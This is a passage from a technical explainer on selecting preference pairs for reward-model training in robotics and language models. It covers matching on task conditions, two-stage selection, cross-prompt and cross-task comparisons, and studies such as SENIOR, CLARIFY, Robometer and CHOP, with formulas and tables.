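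### Selecting pairs in two stages

A good pair is therefore close in task conditions and far apart in behaviour. The designer can select such pairs by measuring the two distances separately, the first from what was fixed before the first action and the second from what happened afterwards:

```
stage 1: candidates = pairs whose task conditions are within the limit

stage 2: for each candidate, measure the difference in behaviour
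         drop candidates whose behaviour is nearly the same
         if a rough reward model exists, drop those it is sure about
         choose from the largest difference down,
             using each episode at most once

check the balance of task conditions across the chosen pairs
```

This example uses four recordings of the larger arm and a distance limit of 0.3 metres. Episode A has its target at 1.00 metre and a smoothness of 0.1. B has 1.05 metres and 0.2, C has 1.20 metres and 1.2, and D has 1.25 metres and 1.3. As before, the judge deducts 1 point per metre of target distance. The last column below shows, for each pair, the weight on smoothness that would explain the judge's preferences if the reward model has no information about the target. The true weight is 1.

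| Pair | Gap between targets | Difference in smoothness | Information | Log-odds for the smoother arm | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 m | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.50 |
| C and D | 0.05 m | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 0.25 m | 1.2 | 0.256 | 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 | 0.79 |
| B and C | 0.15 m | 1.0 | 0.197 | 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85 | 0.85 |

Matching on target distance alone pairs A with B and C with D, for a total information of 0.005. Two-stage selection pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 0.45, about 90 times as much. It also gives a more accurate weight, although the paired targets are farther apart. The bound applies to the remaining error in the log-odds, and dividing that error by the difference in smoothness gives the error in the weight. Any confounding left after matching therefore causes a larger error in the weight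 when the paired trajectories differ very little in behaviour.

A designer has to match episodes on their conditions, such as target distance, before looking for pairs that are easy to judge. In the original smooth-and-jerky example, the judge's scores for a smooth episode and a jerky one with equal targets differ by 1. The scores for two smooth episodes with targets at 1 and 3 metres differ by 2, and those for a smooth episode with a near target and a jerky one with a far target differ by 3. A designer who looked only for pairs that are easy to judge would therefore mostly choose pairs with different targets.

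Even within the limit, the second stage tends to choose pairs whose conditions differ more, because different conditions produce different behaviour. In the table, both chosen pairs have wider gaps between targets than the rejected ones, and the smoother arm has the farther target in each. The designer should therefore check the balance again at the end and tighten the limit if necessary. Selecting for large differences in behaviour also favours pairs with an unrecorded difference, such as a worn motor in one arm, which the balance check can't detect.

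Alternatively, the designer can combine the stages by adding a penalty for similar behaviour to the matching distance, as in the difference-in-differences framework. Keeping the stages separate, however, prevents a large difference in behaviour from compensating for badly matched conditions.

### Experiments with simulated judges

Existing experiments mainly test the second stage (choosing pairs that differ in useful ways) alone rather than combined with a limit on task conditions. In most, a program supplies the labels.

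Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and two sets of prompts, with existing reward models as judges. The best rule chose the set of pairs with the largest determinant of the total information matrix. That determinant is zero if the labels leave any combination of weights undetermined, so the rule favours varied pairs. It performed better and more consistently than choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes or those with the largest predicted difference in reward.

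#### Distinct motion

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, choose pairs of segments in which a robot arm clearly moves, and moves in different directions. They start with random pairs and give each a motion score,

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{t}\hat f_0(p^0_t)+\sum_{t}\hat f_1(p^1_t)}$$

where $p^0_t$ and $p^1_t$ are the gripper's positions at step $t$ in the two segments. The density $\hat f$ is high where a segment has many positions close together, so an arm that stays in one place gets a low score. The method keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. It then finds the main direction of motion in each segment and calculates

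$$d = v_0\cdot v_1$$

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The judge receives the pairs with the lowest $d$. The main direction comes from principal component analysis, which finds a line without a front or back. Unless the software orients these lines consistently, two segments along the same line can score either 1 or −1.

Ni and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World: opening, locking and unlocking a door, opening and closing a window, and pressing a handle. They added their method to two existing preference-learning algorithms, PEBBLE and MRN, and ran each version five times per task. After a million steps, the average success rate rose from 53% to 86% with PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% with MRN. The best of the other methods reached 70%. On the door-locking task, the MRN version needed 250 labels to succeed nearly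 every time, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

The choice of pairs accounts for only part of this gain. The full system also gives the policy a bonus for visiting states that are common in the preference data but that it has rarely visited. With either component removed, the system still did better than plain MRN, but it learned fastest with both. Pair selection contributed most to locking the door, and the exploration bonus did well on pressing the handle.

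The simulated judge always preferred the segment with more reward, however small the difference, so the pairs can't have helped by being easier to judge, although they were chosen partly for that reason. They must have helped by making correct labels more useful. In a separate test on two tasks, mislabelling 10% of the pairs reduced performance sharply.

The score does not account for goals. If targets vary between episodes, arms often move in different directions because their targets lie in different directions. Choosing pairs by direction alone would then favour pairs with mismatched goals, which the first stage is meant to exclude.

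#### Pairs the judge would skip

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge who refuses to answer when two segments are too similar in reward. The judge skipped a pair if the difference was less than 50% of an average segment's reward under the lower threshold, or less than 70% under the higher one.

The method learns from these refusals by training a neural network that converts each segment into an embedding. Training moves two embeddings apart if the judge could choose between the segments, and together if the judge skipped the pair. A second objective groups preferred segments with other preferred ones, and rejected segments with other rejected ones. The method then estimates the distances at which the judge usually answers and draws more pairs from those distances. From these pairs, it selects the ones on which several reward models disagree most.

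The simulated judge answered 76% of the pairs chosen this way in a dial-turning task and 47% in a walking task. When the researchers chose pairs by disagreement alone, it answered 32% and 16%. Disagreement gave the lowest share of answerable pairs of the four methods on all four tasks where they measured it, probably because reward models tend to disagree about which segment is better when the two are close in quality. Christiano and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs may therefore waste many questions on a judge who can't see small differences.

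Over six runs per task, policies trained with the method also had the highest average on all nine tasks with the lower threshold and on eight of nine with the higher one, although some of the differences were small. However, choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear reduced success from 78% to 61% at turning the dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping an object into place. Mu and colleagues think the chosen pairs had become too similar to one another, which would leave some of the reward's weights undetermined.

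*S-EPOA* (2024) addresses the same problem while a policy is still training. The agent first learns a range of skills without any reward, and the method uses those skills to find segments that a judge can tell apart.

#### Mistakes on similar pairs

A judge who can't tell two segments apart may guess instead of skipping. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested what happens when wrong labels are concentrated on similar trajectories. One version of their simulated judge gives the wrong label with probability

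$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert \tau_1-\tau_2\rVert^2}\right)$$

This is harsher than guessing, since at short distances the label is always wrong, whereas a guess is right half the time.

In theory, such mistakes should do relatively little damage. By the first derivative above, a wrong label shifts the weight in proportion to $p\Delta$. With $\theta$ at 1, this is 0.05 for a difference in quality of 0.1 and 0.73 for a difference of 1, or about 14 times as much. Li, Kethireddy and Das explain some of their results in a similar way, but their results are mixed overall. They trained three simulated walking and running robots with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. Errors on similar pairs did less harm than the same number of random errors in only 4 of the 12 comparisons, and 3 of those involved the same robot. With 40% of labels wrong, that robot's average return was 360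 with errors on similar pairs and 120 with random errors. For a four-legged robot with 10% of labels wrong, the average return was lower with errors on similar pairs (443) than with random errors (575). Returns varied widely between the five runs.

Errors did more harm when they fell on pairs that were both similar and uncertain according to the reward model. With only 10% of labels wrong, they did more harm than random errors for all three robots. At 40%, the running robot's return dropped to almost zero, compared with 309 for random errors and 270 for errors based on similarity alone.

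All these runs used RIME, which discards or reverses labels that contradict the reward model's predictions. When two episodes differ in quality by 0.1, the loss is 0.74 for a wrong label and 0.64 for a right one, so wrong labels are hard to detect. Matching episodes closely without requiring different behaviour would produce many such pairs, and a filter like RIME would do little to correct their labels.

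Li, Kethireddy and Das also had a model that interprets images judge the pairs, so the errors were not programmed. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong label 46% of the time, mostly for similar images. The policy trained on its labels still did far better than one trained with the same share of random errors, with a return of −201 compared with −2,237. Larger models made far fewer errors on this task, and policies trained on their labels showed no such advantage over those trained with random errors. In a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal, no model's labels were good enough to train a successful policy.

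#### Differences that resolve uncertainty

Comparing two very different trajectories adds little if they differ only in features whose weights are already known. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, choose pairs that differ in the features whose weights are still uncertain. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people usually attend to some features and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug might carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the arm comes to a person.

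An earlier method sorts the features into those the demonstrations covered well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks about the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the robot tends to choose pairs that differ on them, such as one path that passes close to the person and one that keeps its distance.

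In simulations of two tasks, carrying a kitchen utensil and carrying coffee, the method recovered a better reward than standard active learning. The improvement averaged 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after 4 questions, when the demonstrations had neglected two features.

The robot can also tell the judge which features to focus on. If the judge then ignores everything else, comparing two trajectories that match on those features gives no information. In simulation, this guidance helped at first but could do harm later, because the judge's answers contained no information about how to weigh the ignored features against the others.

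The researchers' set of 50,000 paths would also suit the two-stage method because it contains ten different paths for each of 5,000 combinations of start and goal. A designer could pair only paths with the same start and goal, which gives 45 pairs per combination, and then choose the pairs that differ most on the uncertain features.

### Experiments with people

Mu and colleagues tested whether people have the same difficulty as their simulated judge. The labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and could skip any that were unclear. As the difference in true reward grew, they skipped fewer pairs and agreed with the true reward more often. In a walking task with 100 labels per run, they answered 63% of the pairs chosen by the new method and got 87% of those right, compared with 53% and 67% for pairs chosen by disagreement. The resulting policies had average returns of 421 with the new method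 and 266 with disagreement. These results are only weak evidence about ordinary raters, because they come from three runs and the researchers did the labelling themselves.

People who score episodes one at a time can be inconsistent too. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected scores from 50 people who rated an agent as it acted. They gave very different scores to moments in which the agent behaved almost identically. A rater's standards may drift during a session, which would affect separate scores more than a choice between two clips shown together.

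#### Grouping trajectories for labellers

The largest of these studies to use side-by-side comparisons is *FARPLS*, by Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024). They first interviewed 12 people who had compared recordings of a robot arm moving cans from a table to a bin. The labellers overlooked details, got bored with similar clips, and struggled to decide what mattered before they had seen what the robot could do. They wanted to start with clearly different pairs.

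Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling system that groups trajectories by 11 features related to safety, efficiency and quality of movement, such as collisions, path length and smoothness. It compares trajectories using dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that unfold at different speeds. It then averages the distances for safety, efficiency and quality, and clusters similar trajectories. New labellers first see pairs from clusters they haven't seen yet. After that, the system ranks pairs by several criteria, including how much the two trajectories differ, how familiar the labeller is with that combination of clusters, and how much labellers disagree about it.

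Forty-two people each compared 105 different pairs, plus 10 repeats to check consistency. Half used this system and half used a plain interface that showed pairs in random order. People using the system gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. They also found it easier to establish criteria (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.7) and were less bored. The groups did not differ significantly in mental effort or confidence. However, labelling took 39% longer with the system, averaging 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350. In that extra time, someone with the plain interface could have labelled about 40 more pairs.

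The experiment can't show how much the order of the pairs contributed, because the new system also marked key moments in the videos, displayed unusual feature values and gave feedback on consistency. Its users rated the ordering 6.2 out of 7 for helpfulness. Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, and Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the labels.

The study also suggests how to measure differences in behaviour. In the group with the plain interface, 18 of 21 people overlooked power usage and 14 overlooked contact force, but nobody overlooked collisions. Two episodes that differ only in how hard the gripper squeezes may be far apart in the data yet look identical on video. The second stage should therefore use features that judges can see, or the interface should display the features they can't.

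#### Asking people targeted questions

Merker and colleagues tested their method with 12 people, who compared simulated paths of a robot arm carrying coffee. Each person used four versions of the system, which asked either targeted or untargeted questions, with or without an explanation of what to focus on. Each version asked 10 questions for each of two neglected features. Targeting and explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward, and using both improved it more.

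People found questions with explanations easier and less work to answer, but they did not significantly prefer that version when ranking all four versions. Some liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, while others wanted to weigh all the objectives themselves.

The conditions were favourable in two respects. The researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features, which in practice it would have to infer from the demonstrations. They also told participants the four objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both the laptop and the person. People who are still forming their own objectives may find it harder to focus on one feature at a time.

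## What comparisons across different tasks add

Comparing episodes with the same task conditions shows which behaviour suits that task, but not how an episode of one task compares with an episode of another. Training a policy often doesn't require knowing this, but some other uses of a reward model do, and they need labels or ratings that link the tasks.

### An unknown constant for each task

Let $r(A, g)$ be the score of trajectory A under goal $g$, and suppose we add some amount $c(g)$ to every score under that goal. For two trajectories with the same goal,

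$$[r(A,g)+c(g)]-[r(B,g)+c(g)] = r(A,g)-r(B,g)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two scores in a comparison. If every comparison is within a single goal, adding a constant to all the scores for that goal changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. The constant can differ from goal to goal.

Suppose a reward model scores a clumsy attempt at stacking cups 0 and a good one 1, but scores a clumsy attempt at folding a towel 100 and a good one 101. Within each task, it predicts that the judge will prefer the good attempt 73% of the time. A second model that scores clumsy attempts 0 and good attempts 1 in both tasks makes the same predictions. Their predictions differ only when we compare attempts at different tasks. Between a clumsy fold and a good stack, the first model gives the fold a near-100% chance of being preferred, while the second gives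 the stack a 73% chance. Labels on pairs from the same task therefore can't show which model is right, however many we collect.

Neighbour pairing leaves a similar gap when goals vary continuously, as the reaching arm's targets do. Suppose the reward model receives the target's distance and has to learn how many points the judge deducts per metre. If the true deduction is 1 point per metre and two arms move equally well, a pair with targets 2 metres apart gives about 170 times as much information about the deduction as a pair with targets 0.1 metres apart. Close matching keeps the effect of distance out of the labels, so the model can't learn that effect from them.

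### When the constant matters

The constant is harmless if the agent receives its goal before it acts and can't change that goal. Every available behaviour then gets the same bonus, so the best behaviour remains the best. A robot told to fold a towel learns the same folding technique whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 100 and 101.

An exception occurs when the reward model scores each step and the agent can end the episode early. Suppose a robot should lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward model adds 2 points to every step, the robot gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal the error, because both clips receive the same total bonus. *Reacher* doesn't have this problem because its episodes always last 50 steps.

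If the agent chooses its own goal, the constant can determine which goal it chooses. A household robot with time for one job would fold the towel badly for 100 points and leave the cups unstacked, even if stacking them well would be more useful.

A single threshold for success also requires scores that are comparable across tasks. A threshold of 0.5 would count every attempt by the towel-folding robot as a success, however clumsy, but only good attempts by the cup-stacking robot.

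The problem can arise even within one task if the designer matches short segments on their starting states. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and a hall, every clip stays in one room, and the designer only pairs clips from the same room. The reward model could then add 10 points to every step in the kitchen without changing any of its predictions about which clip is preferred. A robot trained on this reward can move between rooms during an episode, so it would learn to stay in the kitchen. Longer clips that cross the doorway would help, as would comparisons between clips from different rooms.

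### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Language-model training usually compares behaviours under exactly the same task condition. In the standard method that Lambert describes, the reward model scores two answers (the behaviours) to one prompt (the task condition). Exact matches are easy to get because a language model can answer the same prompt any number of times, whereas a robot needs someone or something to put the objects back after each attempt.

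This method leaves an unknown constant for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends testing the model on new pairs, checking its predicted probabilities, and looking at the behaviour it produces.

Those constants matter when a developer uses a reward model to select the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts, for example as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this with answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained otherwise identical reward models, giving some each prompt's true average rating as the target for its average score, some another prompt's average rating, and some no target. Each model then selected the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts.

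The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, selected answers rated 0.12 points higher on average when it had learned the true averages than when it had no target for them. The difference was positive in all five pairs of runs. However, the version without averages was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), so a test using only same-prompt pairs would have favoured the version that selected lower-rated answers.

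Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried removing the constants from six existing reward models. They adjusted each answer's score by subtracting the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. Before the subtraction, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for answers chosen at random. After it, the average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

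The constants in these models therefore contained useful information, even in the three models trained on preference pairs, although such pairs don't determine the constants. A likely reason is that a neural network applies what it learns from one prompt to others. If it learns that factual errors make an answer worse, it will give low scores to all the answers to a prompt that often produces errors.

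But the constants were also partly wrong. In another set of ratings, the average rating varied between prompts by little more than chance would produce, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Thresholds also didn't carry over well between sets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the first set kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in the second set for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the two sets came from different sources.

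### Comparing answers to different prompts

A judge could instead compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to a different prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this can make labels more accurate, because judges make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and answers to different prompts tend to differ more than answers to the same prompt.

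Suppose the scores of answers to one prompt follow a normal curve with a variance of 1, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. The judge then picks the higher-scoring of two answers to the same prompt about 67.5% of the time. If the average score also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, the total variance across prompts is 2, and the judge picks the higher-scoring of two answers to different prompts about 72.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for score distributions that are symmetric with a single peak, assuming the judge's accuracy rises with the difference in score at a decreasing rate.

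A more accurate label isn't necessarily more useful, though. The extra difference comes entirely from the prompts, so the label may show which prompt usually gets better answers rather than what makes an answer good.

#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the idea as part of a study with more than 12,000 setups. They used three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and prompts from two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They also varied the type of reward model, the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They took the labels from an existing reward model and added simulated mistakes, which were more common when two scores were close.

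For the main comparison, the researchers trained each reward model on 40,000 labels, for either same-prompt pairs or random pairs of answers to different prompts. Each model then chose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the researchers scored its choices with the reward model that had supplied the labels. Cross-prompt pairs led to better choices in both datasets. This test compares answers to the same prompt, so the gain can't have come from learning the constants alone.

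To find out when cross-prompt pairs help, the researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and ranked them. When the same-prompt pairs were the two middle answers, which were similar in quality, reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the choice of answers at all, and cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. When the same-prompt pairs were the best and worst answers, cross-prompt pairs had little advantage, though they did no evident harm.

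Cross-prompt pairs thus seem to help mainly when the items in a matched pair are too alike. This may usually be the case, since randomly drawn answers to the same prompt differed in score by about as much as the two middle answers. The results also suggest that a designer can get much of the benefit by choosing more varied answers to the same prompt, as two-stage selection does for trajectories. But that requires knowing which answers differ, and the researchers point out that their two artificial setups need a reward model before any labels exist.

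Shen and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, in the study that used Fisher information to choose pairs. They found that with each of the eight ways of choosing pairs, allowing cross-prompt pairs made labelling more efficient in most cases. The gain was largest when they chose the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. When two answers to the same prompt have nearly equal scores, they are often nearly the same answer, but answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in many features.

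#### Why the judge matters

In both studies, the simulated judge used one scale for all prompts, so "better" always meant the same thing. A person asked whether a good poem is better than a correct sum might compare the quality of the answers, the difficulty of the prompts or the value of the tasks. The simulated scale may not be meaningful across prompts, though, since developers usually train reward models on same-prompt pairs.

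The learned reward models also received the prompt with the answer, so training could attribute the effect of different prompts to the prompts themselves. If a reward model didn't receive the task conditions, training would have to attribute their effect to behaviour, as in the smooth-and-jerky example. These experiments therefore don't show that a designer can safely mix targets when the reward model receives only the arm's movements.

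### Weighting pairs by similarity

Relative Preference Optimization weights cross-prompt pairs by how similar their prompts are, so it works like neighbour pairing with a gradual cutoff. Yin and colleagues tested it in early 2024 on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Newer models have overtaken both, but the study's comparison of weighting schemes is still relevant.

The method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as a measure of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. For a preferred answer to prompt $i$ and a rejected answer to prompt $j$, Relative Preference Optimization calculates the weight

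$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of the two prompts. The distance is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for unrelated ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The sum covers all the rejected answers in the same batch of training data, so the weights for each preferred answer add up to 1. The loss for the pair is then

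$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_{ij}(r_i-r_j)}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

The limit is loose at a temperature of 0.5, where an unrelated prompt gets 14% of the weight of an identical one. In a batch with one rejected answer to the same prompt and seven to unrelated prompts, the seven together get 49% of the weight. A temperature of 0.25 would reduce their share to 11%.

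#### Results

Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in a test set of conversations. For Mistral 7B, the share of comparisons that the model won depended strongly on the weights:

| Comparisons used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Same prompt only (DPO) | 72.3% |
| All pairs in the batch, equally weighted | 68.4% |
| 80% of the weight on the same prompt, the rest shared equally | 69.9% |
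| All pairs, weighted by prompt similarity | 78.5% |

Adding comparisons with arbitrary prompts did slightly worse than using none, while favouring similar prompts did better. We would expect this if differences between prompts distort the comparisons. However, the win rates are all close to multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test set had 256 prompts. If so, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and the gaps between DPO and the two simpler schemes could be due to chance.

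Larger batches are more likely to contain a similar prompt. With two prompts per processor, the win rate was 71.5%, slightly below DPO's. It was about 74.6% with four or six prompts and 78.5% with eight.

Another version is closer to the case of robot episodes, which rarely come with an exact match. The researchers separated the preferred and rejected answers and shuffled them, so that a batch need not include two answers to the same prompt. This version scored higher than DPO on Mistral 7B (75.0% to 72.3%) and on the larger Llama 2 model (70.3% to 63.3%), but lower on the smaller Llama 2 model (61.3% to 63.7%).

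#### A version for images

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, adapted the method to models that generate images from text. They found that multiplying the whole loss by the weight worked better than multiplying the reward difference inside it.

The formula suggests a reason. In the batch of eight described above, the same-prompt pair initially affects training about seven times as strongly as each unrelated pair. When the weight is inside the loss, this ratio changes as the model learns. Once the difference in reward reaches 5 for both pairs, the same-prompt pair has only about 1.3 times as much effect as the unrelated pair, because its loss has almost levelled off and the unrelated pair's hasn't. Multiplying the whole loss by the weight keeps the ratio at seven.

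Gu and colleagues calculated the distance from both the prompts and the images. The images are the model's output, so including them breaks the rule against matching on what the behaviour produced. It also favours pairs of images that look alike. The method still did better than the alternatives they tested, but they did not establish whether a distance based only on prompts would do better still.

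### Judging two tasks by one instruction

Some robotics researchers compare trajectories from different tasks by asking which one fits a stated instruction. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) define preferences this way in *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*. They prefer a trajectory from the target task to one from another task, regardless of quality, and rank two trajectories from the target task by reward. When the target task changes, the preference reverses. They give the example of moving fast, which is good in a running task and bad in yoga.

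A reward model without access to the instruction can't learn from such labels. If running beats yoga in half of the comparisons and loses in the other half, the best it can do is give both the same score. The score has to depend on the instruction as well as the trajectory.

This kind of comparison also leaves the unknown constant in place. The reward model scores both trajectories under the same instruction, so any amount added for that instruction cancels. The table shows how the question determines what a label can reveal:

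| Question to the judge | Difference in score | Does the constant cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two towel-folding episodes is better? | $r(A,\text{towel})-r(B,\text{towel})$ | Yes |
| Which episode, towel or cups, better follows "fold the towel"? | $r(A,\text{towel})-r(B,\text{towel})$ | Yes |
| Which episode, towel or cups, is better overall? | $r(A,\text{towel})-r(B,\text{cups})$ | No |

Suppose robot A folded the towel badly and robot B stacked the cups perfectly. A judge asked which robot better followed the instruction to fold the towel should choose A, but the same judge may choose B if asked which robot did better overall. A designer who mixes answers to these two questions gives the reward model contradictory labels.

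#### Robometer

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used comparisons of this kind to train a reward model for many robots and tasks. Their dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people. The reward model receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames, and predicts which video shows more progress towards the instruction. It also predicts how far the robot in the first video has progressed at each frame, from 0 to 1, and whether it has succeeded.

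No person labels the pairs specifically for this purpose. The software builds them in three ways:

- **Different quality.** It takes two attempts at the same instruction and prefers a success to a failure, or the attempt with the higher recorded progress.
- **Different tasks.** It takes two trajectories with different instructions and picks one of the instructions at random. The trajectory recorded for that instruction wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0.
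- **Rewound video.** It plays part of a successful attempt backwards and prefers the original.

Pairs of different tasks have their own confounder, the scene. If the instruction mentions an oven and only one video shows a kitchen, the reward model can pick the right video by the room alone. Liang and colleagues therefore take half of these pairs from within a single dataset, where the scenes are more likely to look alike. This matches scenes only coarsely. A stricter version would pair two tasks recorded in the same kitchen, like those the image search confused in the wine-bottle example.

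The model was tested on recordings from six robot setups that were not in its training data, with 500 comparisons of each kind per setup. The baseline was RL-VLM-F, which uses GPT-5 mini to compare the last frames of the two videos.

| Pairs | Robometer | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different quality | 82.5% | 55.5% |
| Different tasks | 97.6% | 65.1% |

Recognising which robot is doing the right task is much easier than judging which robot does it better. Robometer would be about 90% accurate on a test set split equally between the two kinds of comparison, which would overstate how well it judges quality. Designers should therefore report accuracy on each kind separately.

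Training on pairs from different tasks did help the model judge quality. Liang and colleagues measured how well its rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Without these pairs, agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on the six setups and from 0.92 to 0.90 on a set of simulated tasks. Removing the rewound videos reduced agreement more, to 0.48 and 0.82.

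These comparisons also address a practical problem in reinforcement learning. An earlier reward model, RoboReward, often gave the top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. When Liang and colleagues trained a robot to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. The two reward models differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the pairs from different tasks.

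#### Finding the constant

Robometer uses one threshold for success, although its comparisons leave the constant unknown. It can do so because it also learns from progress and success labels, in which 0 means no progress and 1 means completion in every task. The average ratings in *Poolwise* play a similar role. Such labels make it possible to compare how fully the agent completed different tasks. They don't show whether a folded towel is worth more than stacked cups, which a robot that chooses its own jobs would need to know.

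To learn the relative value of two tasks, the designer has to ask the judge which task's result is worth more, and give the reward model the goal as an input so that it doesn't attribute the answer to the robot's movements. If the two results are about equally valuable, 100 labels determine the difference between the two tasks' constants with a standard error of about 0.2. With 50 unrelated tasks, comparing one of them with each of the other 49 in this way would take 4,900 labels, seven times as many as Christiano and colleagues used to train a robot on one task. Rating each task's value would take less work, and a designer whose robot never chooses its own goals needs neither comparisons across tasks nor ratings.

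## Removing goal differences without a neighbour search

Neighbour pairing searches existing recordings for episodes with similar task conditions. A designer who can make new recordings can instead give both episodes in a pair the same conditions. With existing recordings, the designer can edit one episode to produce its counterpart, add the goal to the reward model's inputs, or ask the judge a narrower question.

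### Creating both options under identical conditions

When both behaviours in a pair come from the same situation, the effects of its conditions cancel exactly. This includes conditions nobody recorded, such as the lighting or a slippery floor, which a neighbour search would miss. Getting two different behaviours from one situation is difficult, and three studies from 2026 do it in different ways.

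#### Running both options in a simulator

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used a simulated off-road robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For each combination of start, goal and obstacle layout, they generated several clips using trained policies or planners. A person compared two clips from the same combination, chose the better one and ticked reasons such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The robot's motion is partly random, so luck can still decide a comparison, but this adds noise rather than bias.

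The researchers collected 350 comparisons and added the learned reward to the task reward. With the task reward alone, the robot succeeded in 67.5% of runs. A reward model trained only on the preferences made little difference, with success rates of 66.7% and 65.0% at two weights. Success rose to between 68% and 82% when the researchers also trained the model to predict the ticked reasons, penalised large or abruptly changing rewards, or did both, with the penalty alone producing the highest rate.

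Three annotators then compared paths without knowing which policy had produced them. They favoured the policy trained on preferences alone in 33% of comparisons at one weight and 23% at the other, while the other versions were favoured in 65% to 82%. Fair pairs were not enough to produce a good policy here. All the versions used pairs with identical conditions, so the experiment can't show how much worse mismatched pairs would have been.

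#### Drawing several paths on one image

A designer without a simulator can create alternatives by drawing them. For *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) started from camera images and paths that a robot had recorded while driving among people. They drew four paths on each image: the recorded path, the same path rotated to the left and to the right, and a longer or shorter path. An annotator could choose which side this last path should favour. Four paths make six pairs, so 187,920 images gave about 1.13 million comparisons. Two of the eight annotators labelled each image, and the two agreed 79.3% of the time.

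The paths in a pair share everything visible in the image, but the robot drove only one of the four, so the annotators had to imagine what would happen on the others. A pedestrian might step aside for one path and not for another. The last path may also have an advantage if an annotator has already said which side is better.

Seneviratne and colleagues used the preferences to adapt three existing navigation policies. They made three versions of each policy: one imitated the path that won the most comparisons, one maximised a reward model fitted to all the comparisons, and one imitated the recorded path as a baseline. They tested each version in 45 trials on a four-legged robot. The robot reached its goal in 20% of trials after imitating recorded paths, 49% after imitating preferred paths and 56% with the reward model. The last two figures differ by only three successes.

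The reward model receives the image and the path but not the robot's goal, although annotators were supposed to consider progress towards it. Suppose the goal lies to the left at 80% of junctions, and annotators prefer a path towards the goal 88% of the time. They prefer the left path 73% of the time overall, so the reward model scores it about 1 point higher than the right path, even when the robot's goal lies to the right. Using identical conditions within each pair doesn't prevent this, because the best behaviour depends on the goal. The researchers limit this error by penalising the policy for straying from its original version, which does receive the goal.

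#### Comparing a correction with the robot's own plan

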